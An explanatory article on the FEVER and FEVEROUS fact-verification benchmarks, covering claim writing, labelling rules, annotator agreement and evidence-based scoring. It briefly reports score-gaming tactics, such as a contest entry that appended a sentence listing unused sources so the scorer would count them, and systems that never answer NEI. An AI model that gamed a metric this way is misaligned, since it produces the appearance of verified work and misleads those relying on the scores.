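# FEVER, FEVEROUS and the evaluation of fact verification by evidence and sub-claim

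## What a fact verification benchmark tests

Fact verification is the task of deciding whether a body of text supports or contradicts a statement, and identifying the passages that justify the decision. Researchers in natural language processing first took it up to help journalists check politicians' statements. They now also use it to check text that language models write. A fact verification benchmark consists of claims to verify, human annotators' answers, and a rule for scoring a system's output against those answers.

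Much of the later work builds on FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification; Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 short claims. Annotators wrote the claims from Wikipedia sentences, then checked them against the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. They labelled each claim Supported, Refuted or Not Enough Information (NEI). For Supported and Refuted claims, they also recorded the sentences that justify the verdict. FEVEROUS, a 2021 successor, extends the evidence to table cells.

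### From claim to verdict

One FEVER claim states that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. A system receives only this claim and a copy of Wikipedia. It first retrieves documents by ranking millions of articles by how well they match the claim and keeping a handful. It then selects sentences from those articles, and this claim requires two. One, from the article on the 1992 Los Angeles riots, gives "the Rodney King riots" as another name for them and places them in Los Angeles County. The other, from the article on the county, describes it as the most populous in the country. Finally, a classifier takes the claim and both sentences and returns the verdict, Supported.

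The claim doesn't contain the words "Los Angeles", so a search using its wording may not find the article on the county. Claims like this are a minority. Thorne and colleagues found that 16.82% of claims need several sentences combined, and 12.15% need sentences from more than one page.

Most FEVER systems follow these three steps, according to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020). Newsroom fact-checking involves more. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) describes a pipeline that starts with claim detection, which means deciding which statements are worth checking, and ends with writing a justification. FEVER leaves out both stages. The benchmark supplies the claim, and the returned sentences take the place of an explanation.

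Errors accumulate through the pipeline, and even a perfect classifier at the end cannot make up for evidence that earlier steps missed. The baseline system that Thorne and colleagues published with the dataset kept five articles per claim and then five sentences, choosing both by word overlap and giving rarer words more weight. Among development claims that required evidence, the five articles contained all the necessary evidence for 55.30% of claims, and the five sentences did so for 44.22%.

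### Entailment, and finding the text first

The classifier must decide whether a text T gives a reader sufficient reason to accept a hypothesis H, an older problem known as recognising textual entailment, or natural language inference. Under the most widely used definition, T entails H if a human reading T would typically infer that H is most probably true. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) use a series of counterexamples to reach a stricter definition, under which T entails H if a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring what H expresses from what T expresses.

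Korman and colleagues show that entailment cannot be defined as logical implication. A difficult theorem follows logically from its axioms, yet nobody would say that a reader of the axioms can simply infer it. In the other direction, any ordinary reader would take "There are Algerians in Paris" to entail "There are Algerians in France", although the first sentence does not logically imply the second without the fact that Paris is in France, which the text does not state.

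How much evidence a claim needs depends on how much background knowledge annotators may assume. A reader who knows that Los Angeles County is the most populous county in the USA could accept the Rodney King claim from the first sentence alone. Under FEVER's guidelines, annotators were to use common sense but not their own knowledge of the world, so the evidence includes the second sentence. The line between common sense and world knowledge is not sharp, and annotators will sometimes draw it in different places.

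Fact verification differs from textual entailment in that a system must find its sources before it can reason from them, rather than being given the text. Vlachos and Riedel (2014) made this point in *Fact Checking* when they defined the task. A pilot task run by the US standards institute NIST in 2009 fell between the two. Systems had to find every sentence that entailed a given hypothesis, but only within ten news articles on a common topic (*RTE5 Pilot Guidelines*). FEVER enlarged the search to all of Wikipedia.

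Searching for evidence is especially hard when a claim is false, since the claim may not mention the thing that refutes it. Thorne and colleagues give the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", which doesn't mention Hawaii but is refuted by a sentence about Kauai being the oldest Hawaiian island. In their experiments, the best full-pipeline classifier labelled 80.82% of development claims correctly when given the annotators' own sentences, and 52.09% when given sentences that the pipeline had retrieved.

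### Support and truth

A verdict of Supported means that the available sources support the claim, not that the claim is true. Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels True and False because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. In their error analysis, they found that one Wikipedia page ranked Pakistan's economy 41st in the world by GDP and another ranked it 42nd, so a claim giving either rank is supported by one page and contradicted by the other.

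The NEI label also depends on how far the evidence reaches, whatever the annotator privately believes. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to choose NEI for the claim "Shakira is Canadian" when the evidence is Wikipedia's description of her as a Colombian singer. Most people would reject the claim on that evidence, but the description does not exclude the possibility that she holds both citizenships.

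Guo and colleagues make the same point more generally. Most automated systems assume their source is trustworthy and treat veracity as agreement with it. Since they seldom assess the evidence itself, "supported" and "refuted" are more accurate labels than "true" and "false". *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to machine-written text. It counts a statement *s* as attributable to a passage *P* if a generic hearer would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". Suppose *P* says that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and that his album *Wonderwall Music* was released in November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out is attributable to *P*, since the hearer only has to subtract. It would still be attributable if *P* had the dates wrong, because Rashkin and colleagues leave the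 quality of the source to a separate measure.

### Datasets before FEVER

Earlier datasets did label claims by their truth, because they took their labels from journalists. Vlachos and Riedel defined fact-checking as assigning a truth value to a claim in a particular context. They examined 221 statements that PolitiFact and the fact-checking blog of Britain's Channel 4 had already rated, and judged 106 of them suitable. They dropped statements about causes or the future, and those whose verdict rested on material not available online. The verdicts used a five-point scale from True to False. British chancellor George Osborne's claim that real household disposable income was rising got the middle rating, because the answer depended on which periods one compared.

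To check most of those statements, a system would have needed to find statistics and calculate with them, and 106 examples were far too few to train one. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, solved the problem of size with 12,836 PolitiFact statements and six labels. However, PolitiFact's analyses were not in a form that a program could use as evidence, so Wang's classifiers worked from the wording of the claim and facts about the speaker, such as party, job and record of past ratings. The best of them reached 27.4% accuracy on the test set, against 20.8% for always guessing the most common label. Even a much higher score would have been hard to interpret, because a classifier of this kind learns how false statements tend to be worded and, as Guo and colleagues point out, cannot detect a well-written falsehood.

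Another approach gave systems the evidence, so they didn't have to search for it. The Fake News Challenge of 2017 paired 300 claims with about 2,600 news articles and had systems predict whether an article supported, disputed or merely discussed a claim, a task close to entailment. FEVER was the first of these datasets to combine a large number of claims with a search for evidence and a record of which sentences count as evidence.

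### Three levels of scoring

If a dataset records evidence as well as verdicts, a system can be scored on both. Claim-level evaluation compares the system's verdict with the annotators' verdict. Evidence-level evaluation compares the sentences the system returned with the gold evidence, which is the set of sentences the annotators recorded. Sub-claim-level evaluation splits the claim into parts that can be checked separately, which some papers call atomic facts, and scores the verdict and evidence for each part.

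The Rodney King claim has two such parts: the riots took place in Los Angeles County, and Los Angeles County is the most populous in the USA. A system that finds only the sentence about the riots and answers Supported would get full marks at the claim level but fail at the evidence level, because its evidence is incomplete. Only a sub-claim score would show that the system had not verified the statement about population.

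A few measures recur at all three levels:

- *Accuracy* is the share of items that a system labels correctly.
- *Precision* is the share of what a system returns that is right.
- *Recall* is the share of what it should have returned that it did return.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which stays low if either of them is low.
- *Kappa* measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

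If two annotators agree on 80% of claims and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators, and Fleiss's kappa handles a larger group. Five FEVER annotators labelled the same 7,506 claims and reached a Fleiss kappa of 0.6841, which Thorne and colleagues considered encouraging given that each annotator also had to find the evidence.

A system's score can change considerably when a benchmark checks its evidence as well as its verdicts. The FEVER baseline gave the correct verdict for 50.91% of test claims, compared with about 33% for random guessing. When Thorne and colleagues also required correct evidence for Supported and Refuted verdicts, accuracy fell to 31.87%. The evidence had a recall of 45.89% and a precision of 10.79%, for an F1 of 17.47%. Precision was low partly because the system returned five sentences per claim, while most claims need one.

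Measures can also differ within a level. *GANDR* (2026) describes an automatic checker that splits legal answers into claims and gives each claim one of four labels according to how well its citation supports it. Measured against human annotators, the checker detected claims that need attention with a precision of 0.802 and a recall of 0.875. It chose the same label as the annotators only 45.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.275. It is therefore useful for finding suspect claims but unreliable for identifying what is wrong with them. The annotators also worked from the checker's list of claims, so the recall figure does not account for claims that the splitting step dropped.

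### Long answers with citations

A FEVER claim averages 9.4 words and punctuation marks. A language model's answer to a research question may run to several pages, with a link after every other sentence, so a single verdict on the whole answer would be of little use. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions that a reader might have about such a link, whose answers can differ widely: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose.

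*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations. For the frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims that cited them. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing longer searches, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links stayed as good as before. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a language model made the judgements, after a manual review of 50 to 100 of its decisions.

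For other benchmarks, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites citation accuracy of 78% to 94% on one set of research tasks and 65% citation quality for the best system on another. The systems, the tasks and the rules for what counts as support all differ, and readers cannot tell from the headline figures how much of the spread comes from each.

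The usual measure is citation recall, which Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, define as the share of claims that their cited sources support. The result depends on how support is checked. In *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, Truong and Tian (2026) describe their entry to a contest in writing fact-checking articles, which were scored partly on citations and use of the supplied sources. Their program ended articles with a sentence listing any sources that had no usable text, so that the scorer would count them. Their entry scored 0.902 for evidence coverage, against 0.329 for the organisers' baseline. Truong and Tian say that adding this sentence reflects no real engagement with those sources.

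A check for support can hide unsupported details if it treats each sentence as one unit. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had fourteen models answer 222 clinical questions from medical guidelines and back every claim with a verbatim quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims. The quotations gave at least partial support to 97.7% of the claims and full support to 37.1%. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share with full support rose to 85.1%, so for many of these claims the answer had quoted only some of the available evidence. Finding out which details lack evidence requires scoring the parts of each sentence separately.

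## How FEVER and FEVEROUS were built, and why each claim gets one verdict

In both FEVER and FEVEROUS, annotators gave each claim a single verdict instead of scoring its parts separately. This was a natural choice for FEVER, whose annotators had to write claims that state only one fact. FEVEROUS also uses a single verdict, although its claims are more than two and a half times as long and often state several facts.

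### Writing the FEVER claims

FEVER's annotators started from sentences that Thorne and colleagues drew at random from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular articles in a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. Thorne (2022) explains in a doctoral thesis, *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims*, that opening sections contain a lot of information in little text, so annotators could write claims and find evidence quickly.

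An annotator read one of these sentences and wrote several true claims from it. Each claim had to be a single sentence about one aspect of one entity, normally the subject of the article. It had to name the entity instead of using a pronoun, and could not contain vague wording such as "might be".

If annotators had written claims from the source sentence alone, the claims would have been little more than paraphrases, which are trivial to verify. But if they had drawn freely on their own knowledge, Wikipedia might not have contained evidence for the claims. As a compromise, the interface showed them a "dictionary" with the first sentence of every article that the source sentence linked to. For example, one source sentence lists India's neighbours, and the dictionary entry for China describes it as the world's most populous country. An annotator combined the two into a claim that India shares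 a land border with the world's most populous country.

At this stage every claim agreed with Wikipedia. To get claims that did not, the same annotators altered them in six ways, which Thorne and colleagues call mutations. Their guidelines illustrate the six with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK":

- *Rephrase:* President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom.
- *Negate:* Obama has never been to the UK before.
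- *Substitute something similar:* Barack Obama visited France.
- *Substitute something dissimilar:* Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner.
- *Make it more specific:* Barack Obama made a state visit to London.
- *Make it more general:* Barack Obama visited a country in the EU.

A mutation does not determine the verdict. Obama did visit France, so that substitution replaces one true claim with another. In FEVER, someone other than the claim's writer labelled it after it was written. SNLI, the entailment dataset that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues released with *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), used a different procedure. Its annotators knew the label before they wrote each sentence, because they were shown a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that was definitely false and one that might be true.

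In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", so Thorne and colleagues had the interface highlight any mutation containing the word. In *Maintaining Quality in FEVER Annotation*, Schulte, Binau and Derczynski (2020) found that 86% of the claims that still contained "not" were Refuted, in samples with equal numbers of each verdict. But only about 4% of claims contain the word, and Schulte and colleagues judged the dataset fairly free of such clues to the verdict.

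Dissimilar substitutions often produced nonsense, such as a claim about articulated trucks with "cat" in place of "truck". According to Thorne, the annotators who later labelled the claims flagged 12.4% of those with dissimilar substitutions as vague or ambiguous, compared with 1.6% of unaltered claims. The dataset excludes all flagged claims.

Mutation also produced many FEVER claims that are close variants of one another. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tests a verification system on 100 FEVER claims and sorts them into 43 families of variants. It resamples whole families for its error estimates because a system that gets one variant wrong may well get the others wrong for the same reason.

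### Labelling the FEVER claims

The annotators who labelled a claim knew which article it came from but did not see the source sentence. The interface showed the opening sections of that article and of the articles it linked to. Annotators could add any other Wikipedia page by pasting its address. Thorne and colleagues advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim.

Annotators first looked for a sentence that would, on its own, give a reader strong reason to believe the claim was true or false. If one sentence was not enough, they added others until the group met the same standard. They chose NEI when they could find nothing in Wikipedia that would justify either verdict, and they recorded no evidence for those claims.

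Borderline cases soon came up, and the annotators agreed on rulings for the common ones:

- Someone who won five Academy Awards also won three, so a claim of three is Supported.
- A list of a person's jobs may be incomplete. An article that describes someone as an actor therefore cannot refute the claim that the person is a lawyer.
- Verb tense does not matter unless the claim gives a date. "Neil Armstrong is an astronaut" is Supported, but "Neil Armstrong was an astronaut in 2013" is Refuted because Armstrong had died by then.

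Around 82% of the claims that annotators wrote were mutations, yet half of the finished dataset is Supported, with 23% Refuted and 26% NEI. Many mutated claims evidently still agreed with Wikipedia, as one would expect from rephrasing or generalising. Thorne and colleagues balanced the development and test sets so that each verdict accounts for a third of the claims.

### Why one verdict suited FEVER

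FEVER's claims were simple by design, and a claim about a single fact needs only one verdict. Thorne says this kept the claims unambiguous and easy enough to reason about, when finding and recording evidence was already hard. Thorne and colleagues also observed that a sentence from an encyclopedia or a newspaper can contain several claims, which makes it difficult to check against evidence. They suggested using FEVER to study how to extract short claims from such sentences, which they saw as a separate task from verification.

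The three verdicts come from research on textual entailment. *Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) recounts that this research began with two labels, for whether or not a text entails a hypothesis, and had moved to three by 2008: entailment, contradiction and unknown. Thorne calls FEVER's Supported, Refuted and NEI "a variation" on this set and gives two practical reasons for staying close to it. First, verification then takes the same form as entailment, where a model reads two texts and assigns one of three labels, so researchers can adapt existing models. The first FEVER baseline did this with a classifier that had scored well on SNLI. Second, shared labels let researchers compare models across datasets and train them on one dataset for use on another.

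FEVER's labels require less than strict entailment. To prove every claim, annotators would have had to find evidence for each piece of background knowledge, then for whatever that evidence assumed, and so on. Thorne says this regress would have made annotation too burdensome.

Another option was to use the finer rating scales that journalists use. Thorne and Vlachos argue against these in *Automated Fact Checking* (2018) because the reasoning behind a rating such as "half-true" is complex, sometimes inconsistent and probably hard for a model to learn. Adding a third label for missing information to Supported and Refuted is a much smaller change, which Guo and colleagues describe as "a simple extension".

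None of these arguments is about whether each part of a claim should have its own label, and the question would have been odd for claims meant to have only one part. Annotation time and ease of scoring were probably also reasons to use a single verdict, though this is an inference. At two minutes per claim, labelling FEVER once would take more than 6,000 hours. Labelling each part separately would have taken longer, and annotators would first have had to agree on where each part begins and ends. With one label per claim, a program can score verdicts by counting matches.

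The rule of one fact per claim did not always hold. Thorne and colleagues allowed the fact to be "arbitrarily complex", and the claim about the Rodney King riots has two parts that a reader could check separately. Even the guidelines include an example that joins two facts: "George Washington was a soldier, born in 1732." They support it by combining a sentence about Washington's military command with another that gives his birth date. They also describe a third sentence as sufficient on its own, although, as printed there, it mentions that Washington was a soldier but gives no birth date. This small slip shows how easily someone can overlook one part of a claim when judging the whole.

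### FEVEROUS and its longer claims

Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) built *FEVEROUS* to test whether systems can use tables as well as prose. They used a December 2020 copy of Wikipedia and allowed evidence from almost anywhere in an article, including tables, lists and the summary boxes beside the text. The smallest unit of evidence is a sentence, a table cell, a table caption or a list item.

Annotators started from a "highlight", which was either four consecutive sentences or a table of 5 to 50 rows. Tables were twice as common as sentences. From each highlight, an annotator wrote three claims:

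- A *Type I* claim uses only the highlight. It could not simply paraphrase a sentence. Annotators had to combine at least two sentences or, where possible, several table cells.
- A *Type II* claim adds information from elsewhere in the same article or from other articles.
- A *Type III* claim is a mutation of one of the other two. The software chose negation or a change of entity 30% of the time each, a more specific or more general version 15% each, and a paraphrase 10%.

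In one of the guidelines' examples, the Type I claim is that Luke Summerfield had the most assists at Shrewsbury Town in 2013, and the Type II version is that the player with the most assists there that year also played for Liverpool. To check the second claim, a reader has to identify the player from a table and then look up his career elsewhere. FEVEROUS's annotators had to combine several pieces of information in this way, while FEVER's had to keep to one.

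People tend to write true claims, so Aly and colleagues specified the verdict for each Type I claim, making half Supported and half Refuted. For the other types, annotators could write whatever they liked. The team also checked during annotation whether particular words were becoming linked to particular verdicts. As a result, it is hard to predict a FEVEROUS claim's verdict from its wording. A model that saw only the claims reached 58% accuracy, compared with 56% for always guessing Supported. A similar test on FEVER gave about 62%, compared with 33% for guessing.

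A different annotator then verified each claim by searching Wikipedia freely, taking 165 seconds on average. Annotators could record up to three evidence sets, each sufficient for the verdict on its own. Unlike in FEVER, they also recorded the most relevant evidence for NEI claims. Anyone still searching after ten minutes had to submit NEI, so the label can also mean that time ran out.

| | FEVER | FEVEROUS |
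|---|---|---|
| Claims | 185,445 | 87,026 |
| Average claim length (words and punctuation marks) | 9.4 | 25.3 |
| Where evidence can come from | Opening sections of articles | Whole articles, including tables and lists |
| Average evidence | 1.2 sentences | 1.4 sentences and 3.3 table cells |
| Supported | 93,367 (50%) | 49,115 (56%) |
| Refuted | 43,107 (23%) | 33,669 (39%) |
| NEI | 48,971 (26%) | 4,242 (5%) |
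| Agreement on verdicts (kappa) | 0.68 | 0.65 |

About two-fifths of FEVEROUS's evidence sets contain only sentences, a third contain only table cells, and the rest contain both. Aly and colleagues put a larger share of the scarce NEI claims into the test set, where they make up 19% of claims.

### One verdict for several facts

FEVEROUS claims have several parts, so its guidelines had to specify how the parts determine the verdict. For a Supported claim, "every piece of information has to be verified by evidence", but for a Refuted claim, the evidence "only needs to be sufficient to refute one part of the claim".

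The guidelines illustrate this with an invented claim that the scientist Mary Lamb owned five sheep with black fleece but used none of them in her experiments. Before choosing Supported, an annotator has to verify five things:

1. A person named Mary Lamb exists.
2. She is a scientist.
3. She owned five sheep.
4. The sheep had black fleece.
5. She did not use them in any of her experiments.

If a Wikipedia sentence stated that Lamb owned four sheep, it would refute the whole claim. The annotator would record that sentence, plus anything needed to confirm that it was about the right Mary Lamb. The instructions say not to add evidence for the correct parts.

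This is an aggregation rule, a way of turning the labels of several sub-claims into one verdict. If the labels are ranked Refuted < NEI < Supported, the verdict on a claim with parts s₁ to sₙ is the lowest label that any part receives:

verdict = min(label(s₁), …, label(sₙ))

A claim with four supported parts and one part without evidence is therefore NEI. Aly and colleagues leave that case implicit, but the annotation guidelines for *AVeriTeC* (2023), a later dataset of real-world claims, state explicitly that a supported part and an NEI part together give NEI. A refuted part and an NEI part give Refuted. Claims that one thing caused another are an exception. Annotators label the causal link itself, since both events may have happened without one causing the other.

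FEVEROUS annotators thus had to think about sub-claims, but the published data does not include their judgements on each one. An entry contains the claim, its verdict, the evidence sets, a log of the annotator's searches and a note on what made the claim hard to verify. It does not link any evidence sentence or cell to the part of the claim it supports. For example, one claim names the screenwriter of the film *Red Sundown*, the author of the story behind it and three of that author's pen names. Its evidence is two table cells and a sentence, and the whole claim has a single verdict of Supported.

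Aly and colleagues do not explain why they kept one verdict per claim. The most likely reason is continuity with FEVER, since several of the same researchers worked on both datasets and the annual FEVER workshop used FEVEROUS for its 2021 competition. Aly and colleagues recognized that longer claims raise new questions, such as whether the order in which a system checks the parts matters, and released the search logs to help researchers study this.

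Later datasets mostly followed the same convention. The survey *Scientific Fact-Checking* (2023) finds that most datasets of scientific claims use FEVER's three labels. The exception is PUBHEALTH, which has a "mixed" label for claims that contain both true and false statements, but the label doesn't show which statements are false.

Researchers who reuse FEVEROUS keep its single verdict for each claim. *MExAS* (2026) turns the dataset into a search task in which a system must find all 2,020 refuted claims in a collection of 50,505. In this task, a claim with one wrong detail counts the same as one that is wrong throughout.

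### The same claim under different rules

The two datasets can give different verdicts even to a claim with a single fact. On the same evidence, "Shakira is Canadian" is NEI under FEVER's rules but Refuted under FEVEROUS's. To refute it in FEVER, an annotator would need more explicit evidence, such as a statement that Canada had denied her citizenship.

Aly and colleagues considered the NEI verdict "forced and unnatural", since the article gives no reason to think Shakira might be Canadian. When a claim was open to more than one reading, they had annotators ask themselves: "Would you consider yourself misled by the claim given the evidence you found?" If so, the claim was Refuted. A Supported verdict still required explicit evidence, so the two verdicts had different standards of proof.

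The problem is older than either dataset. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues discuss two sentences that each report a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but are compatible if there were two. Similarly, Shakira's Colombian nationality contradicts the claim only under the unstated assumption that a person has just one nationality.

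FEVEROUS's question relies on what an ordinary reader would think. The guidelines contrast the Shakira example with a claim that she was diagnosed with type II diabetes, when the evidence is only that she was diagnosed with diabetes at the age of 10. According to the guidelines, a specialist would recognise the claim as false, but most people would not, so the verdict is NEI. Aly and colleagues accept that this approach leaves more room for ambiguity, because it depends partly on what an annotator expects a Wikipedia article to mention. A long article about a famous singer would probably mention a second nationality, but a short one about a minor footballer might well leave out a club, and annotators could disagree about whether the omission counts against a claim.

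A system that learned FEVER's rule would therefore lose marks on FEVEROUS for an answer that FEVER treats as correct. This difference may also help explain why NEI claims make up only 5% of FEVEROUS, compared with 26% of FEVER. Other plausible causes are that annotators could search whole articles, which contain more evidence, and that Type I claims had to be Supported or Refuted from the start.

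The meaning of NEI varies even more across other datasets. *Scientific Fact-Checking* notes that in SciFact, a collection of claims about research papers, NEI means that none of the candidate abstracts contains suitable evidence. Elsewhere it can mean that the evidence describes the question as unsettled.

### Where annotators disagree

Annotators agreed on verdicts to a similar degree in the two datasets. For FEVEROUS, Aly and colleagues measured agreement on 8,474 repeat annotations, about 10% of the total. Kappa was 0.65 both between pairs of annotators and among groups of three, close to FEVER's 0.68. If the samples had the same mix of verdicts as the full datasets, any two annotators agreed on roughly 80% of claims in each.

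Annotators agree more often when they do not have to find the evidence themselves. Kappa was about 0.70 for SNLI, which gave annotators the text, and 0.75 for TabFact, which gave them the Wikipedia table each claim was about. In FEVEROUS, annotators agreed more on verdicts when they had selected similar evidence. Pairs of annotators selected identical evidence for 42% of claims, and the kappa for their verdicts on those claims was 0.92. It fell steadily as their evidence diverged, to 0.11 when they had no evidence in common. In a third of disagreements, one annotator had chosen NEI, although NEI claims are only 5% of the dataset. Aly and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from the evidence.

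Checks on FEVER also found more problems with evidence than with verdicts. Thorne and colleagues re-examined 227 finished examples and judged 91.2% of them correct. Only four had the wrong verdict. In most of the other annotation errors, the verdict was right but the evidence was insufficient. In a separate check, expert annotators, who had no suggested time limit, searched Wikipedia for every sentence that could serve as evidence for a sample of claims. The regular annotators had found 72% of these sentences. *The fact extraction and verification FEVER shared task*, which describes a competition based on the dataset, attributes the missing evidence to a trade-off between speed and completeness. The experts also missed evidence that regular annotators had found for about 200 of the experts' 2,079 claims, mostly where the experts had chosen NEI.

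The figure of 0.92 does not prove that annotators would agree almost perfectly if everyone had the same evidence. Claims that a single obvious sentence can settle are probably easier both to judge and to find evidence for. FEVEROUS's guidelines also make the evidence depend on the verdict. An annotator who considers a claim Supported has to record evidence for every part, while one who considers it Refuted records only what contradicts it. Two annotators who reach opposite verdicts on a claim with several parts will usually record different evidence, even if they have read the same page. The instructions therefore create some of the link between evidence and agreement.

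Some disagreements arise because the right verdict is open to debate, not because someone made a mistake. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a search for wrong labels in fact verification benchmarks, in which an automatic check flagged suspect examples and people reviewed them. The reviewers classed 159 of the flagged examples as ambiguous for this reason.

In the remaining two-thirds of FEVEROUS disagreements, one annotator chose Supported and the other Refuted. Aly and colleagues identify four causes, without saying how common each one is:

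- Annotators miscounted when a claim required them to count many table cells.
- They overlooked a detail in a long claim that the evidence refuted.
- They could not find the relevant page, for instance because its title does not appear in the claim.
- They made accidental errors, probably because the task is complicated.

Overlooked details are a particular risk when a claim has several parts and only one verdict. Suppose two annotators check the claim about Mary Lamb, and Wikipedia confirms everything except the number of sheep. One misses the discrepancy and chooses Supported, while the other notices it and chooses Refuted. They agree on four of the five parts, but the dataset's agreement figures reflect only their opposite verdicts. With a label for each part, they would disagree only on the number of sheep, and a reviewer could resolve the disagreement by checking one sentence.

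## How the FEVER and FEVEROUS scores count evidence

The FEVER and FEVEROUS scores are each the percentage of claims for which a system's verdict matches the annotators' verdict and its evidence includes everything in at least one gold evidence set. They differ mainly on claims labelled "not enough information" (NEI), for which only FEVEROUS requires evidence.

### A complete set or nothing

Let y be the gold verdict on a claim and G the collection of its gold evidence sets, and let ŷ and Ê be the verdict and evidence that a system returns. Aly and colleagues define the FEVEROUS score for that claim as:

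score = 1 if ŷ = y and E ⊆ Ê for at least one set E in G; otherwise 0

The FEVER score follows the same rule for Supported and Refuted claims. For NEI claims, it requires only the correct verdict, with no condition on E.

Suppose a claim has two gold sets, {a, b} and {c}. Sentences a and b justify the verdict only in combination, while c does so alone. If a system gives the right verdict, its score depends on the evidence as follows:

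| Evidence returned | Gold sentences found | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, d, e, f, g | 1 | 20% | 0 |
| c, d, e, f, g | 1 | 20% | 1 |
| c | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| a, b, c, d, e | 3 | 60% | 1 |

Returning {a, d, e, f, g} earns no point because b is missing, while returning {c, d, e, f, g} earns the point even though every sentence except c is irrelevant. Leaving out the irrelevant sentences or finding both gold sets does not raise the score.

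### Why extra sentences cost nothing

Without a limit on evidence, a system could return all of Wikipedia and satisfy the evidence condition for every claim. FEVER therefore allows at most five sentences, as the winners of its 2018 competition explain in *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (2018). FEVEROUS allows five sentences and 25 table cells, with captions and list items counting as cells. Aly and colleagues chose these limits so that systems could submit the evidence required for each claim in the development and test sets. *Fact Extraction and VERification Over Unstructured and Structured information (FEVEROUS) Shared Task* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports that the scorer in the 2021 competition discarded anything over the limit.

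Including precision in the score would also have discouraged irrelevant evidence, but Aly and colleagues decided against it because the annotators had probably not recorded all the valid evidence. A valid sentence that the annotators had missed would have counted as a mistake. Under a fixed limit, such a sentence takes up one of the five places but is not penalized.

As a result, systems score higher when they submit as much evidence as the limit allows. *Enhancing Structured Evidence Extraction for Fact Verification* (Wu, Hu and Feng, 2023) tested this on FEVEROUS by removing evidence that its system rated below a threshold. With no threshold, evidence precision on the development set was 10.60% and the FEVEROUS score was 49.73%. At the highest threshold, precision rose to 23.39% but the score fell to 42.56%. Verdict accuracy fell only slightly, from 74.68% to 73.99%, so most of the loss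 came from evidence sets that were no longer complete.

Trimming evidence does less harm on FEVER, probably because most of its claims need only one sentence. *GEAR* (2019) applied a threshold that raised evidence precision from 24.08% to 70.61%. The highest FEVER score that the remaining evidence would allow fell only from 91.10% to 87.70%.

Papelo, the team with by far the highest precision in the 2018 competition, finished fourth. Its precision was 92.18% and it also had the highest evidence F1, but it found complete evidence for only 50.02% of the claims that needed it. The runner-up found complete evidence for 82.84% of those claims, but its precision was 22.16%, so someone checking its verdicts would have had to read several unhelpful sentences for each useful one.

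### The NEI loophole

A third of FEVER's test claims are NEI, so a program that always answers NEI and returns no evidence scores 33.33%, as *The fact extraction and verification FEVER shared task* points out. That is higher than the 31.87% Thorne and colleagues first reported for their baseline.

Eight of the 23 teams in the 2018 competition also scored below 33.33%. One of them found complete evidence for 86.07% of the claims that needed it, more than any other team, but scored 28.67%. Its verdicts were correct for exactly a third of claims. One would expect these figures if the system had labelled every claim Supported, or every claim Refuted.

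The NEI rule also raises the ceiling for systems that do search. If a system finds complete evidence for a share r of the Supported and Refuted claims, and its classifier then makes no mistakes, its FEVER score is:

1/3 + (2/3) × r

The baseline had an r of 44.22% on the development set, which gives a ceiling of 62.81%. A system could therefore reach a FEVER score above 60% without finding adequate evidence for most of the claims that need it.

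FEVEROUS closes this loophole by requiring a complete gold evidence set for NEI claims too. A system that always answers NEI can therefore score at most 19%, the share of NEI claims in the test set, and only if its retrieval is perfect. The evidence for these claims is especially hard to match. On the development set, Wu and colleagues found complete evidence for 41.72% of NEI claims, compared with more than 61% for each of the other verdicts. Several passages may be equally relevant without settling the claim, and an annotator may have recorded only one.

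A system can do well on FEVEROUS without ever recognising that the evidence is insufficient. Some developers ignored NEI claims because they had so little to gain from them. The two best systems in the 2021 competition never answered NEI, and the runner-up, again called Papelo, had relabelled the NEI claims in its training data as Supported. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, Chen and Li (2026) took an existing system that had failed to identify any NEI claims and changed some of its answers to NEI. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts, rose from 49.34% to 54.16%. Its FEVEROUS score fell slightly, from 35.16% to 34.78%, because 54 claims lost their point and only 24 gained one.

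FEVER's lack of evidence for NEI claims also makes it harder to train a classifier, because developers must supply their own. Thorne and colleagues compared two methods. One paired each NEI claim with a random Wikipedia sentence, and the other with a sentence from the article that best matched the claim. Given gold evidence for the other claims, the classifier trained with random sentences was more accurate (88.00% against 80.82%). In the full pipeline, its FEVER score was lower (23.53% against 32.57%), because real searches return sentences on the right topic and this classifier often labelled them as support or refutation.

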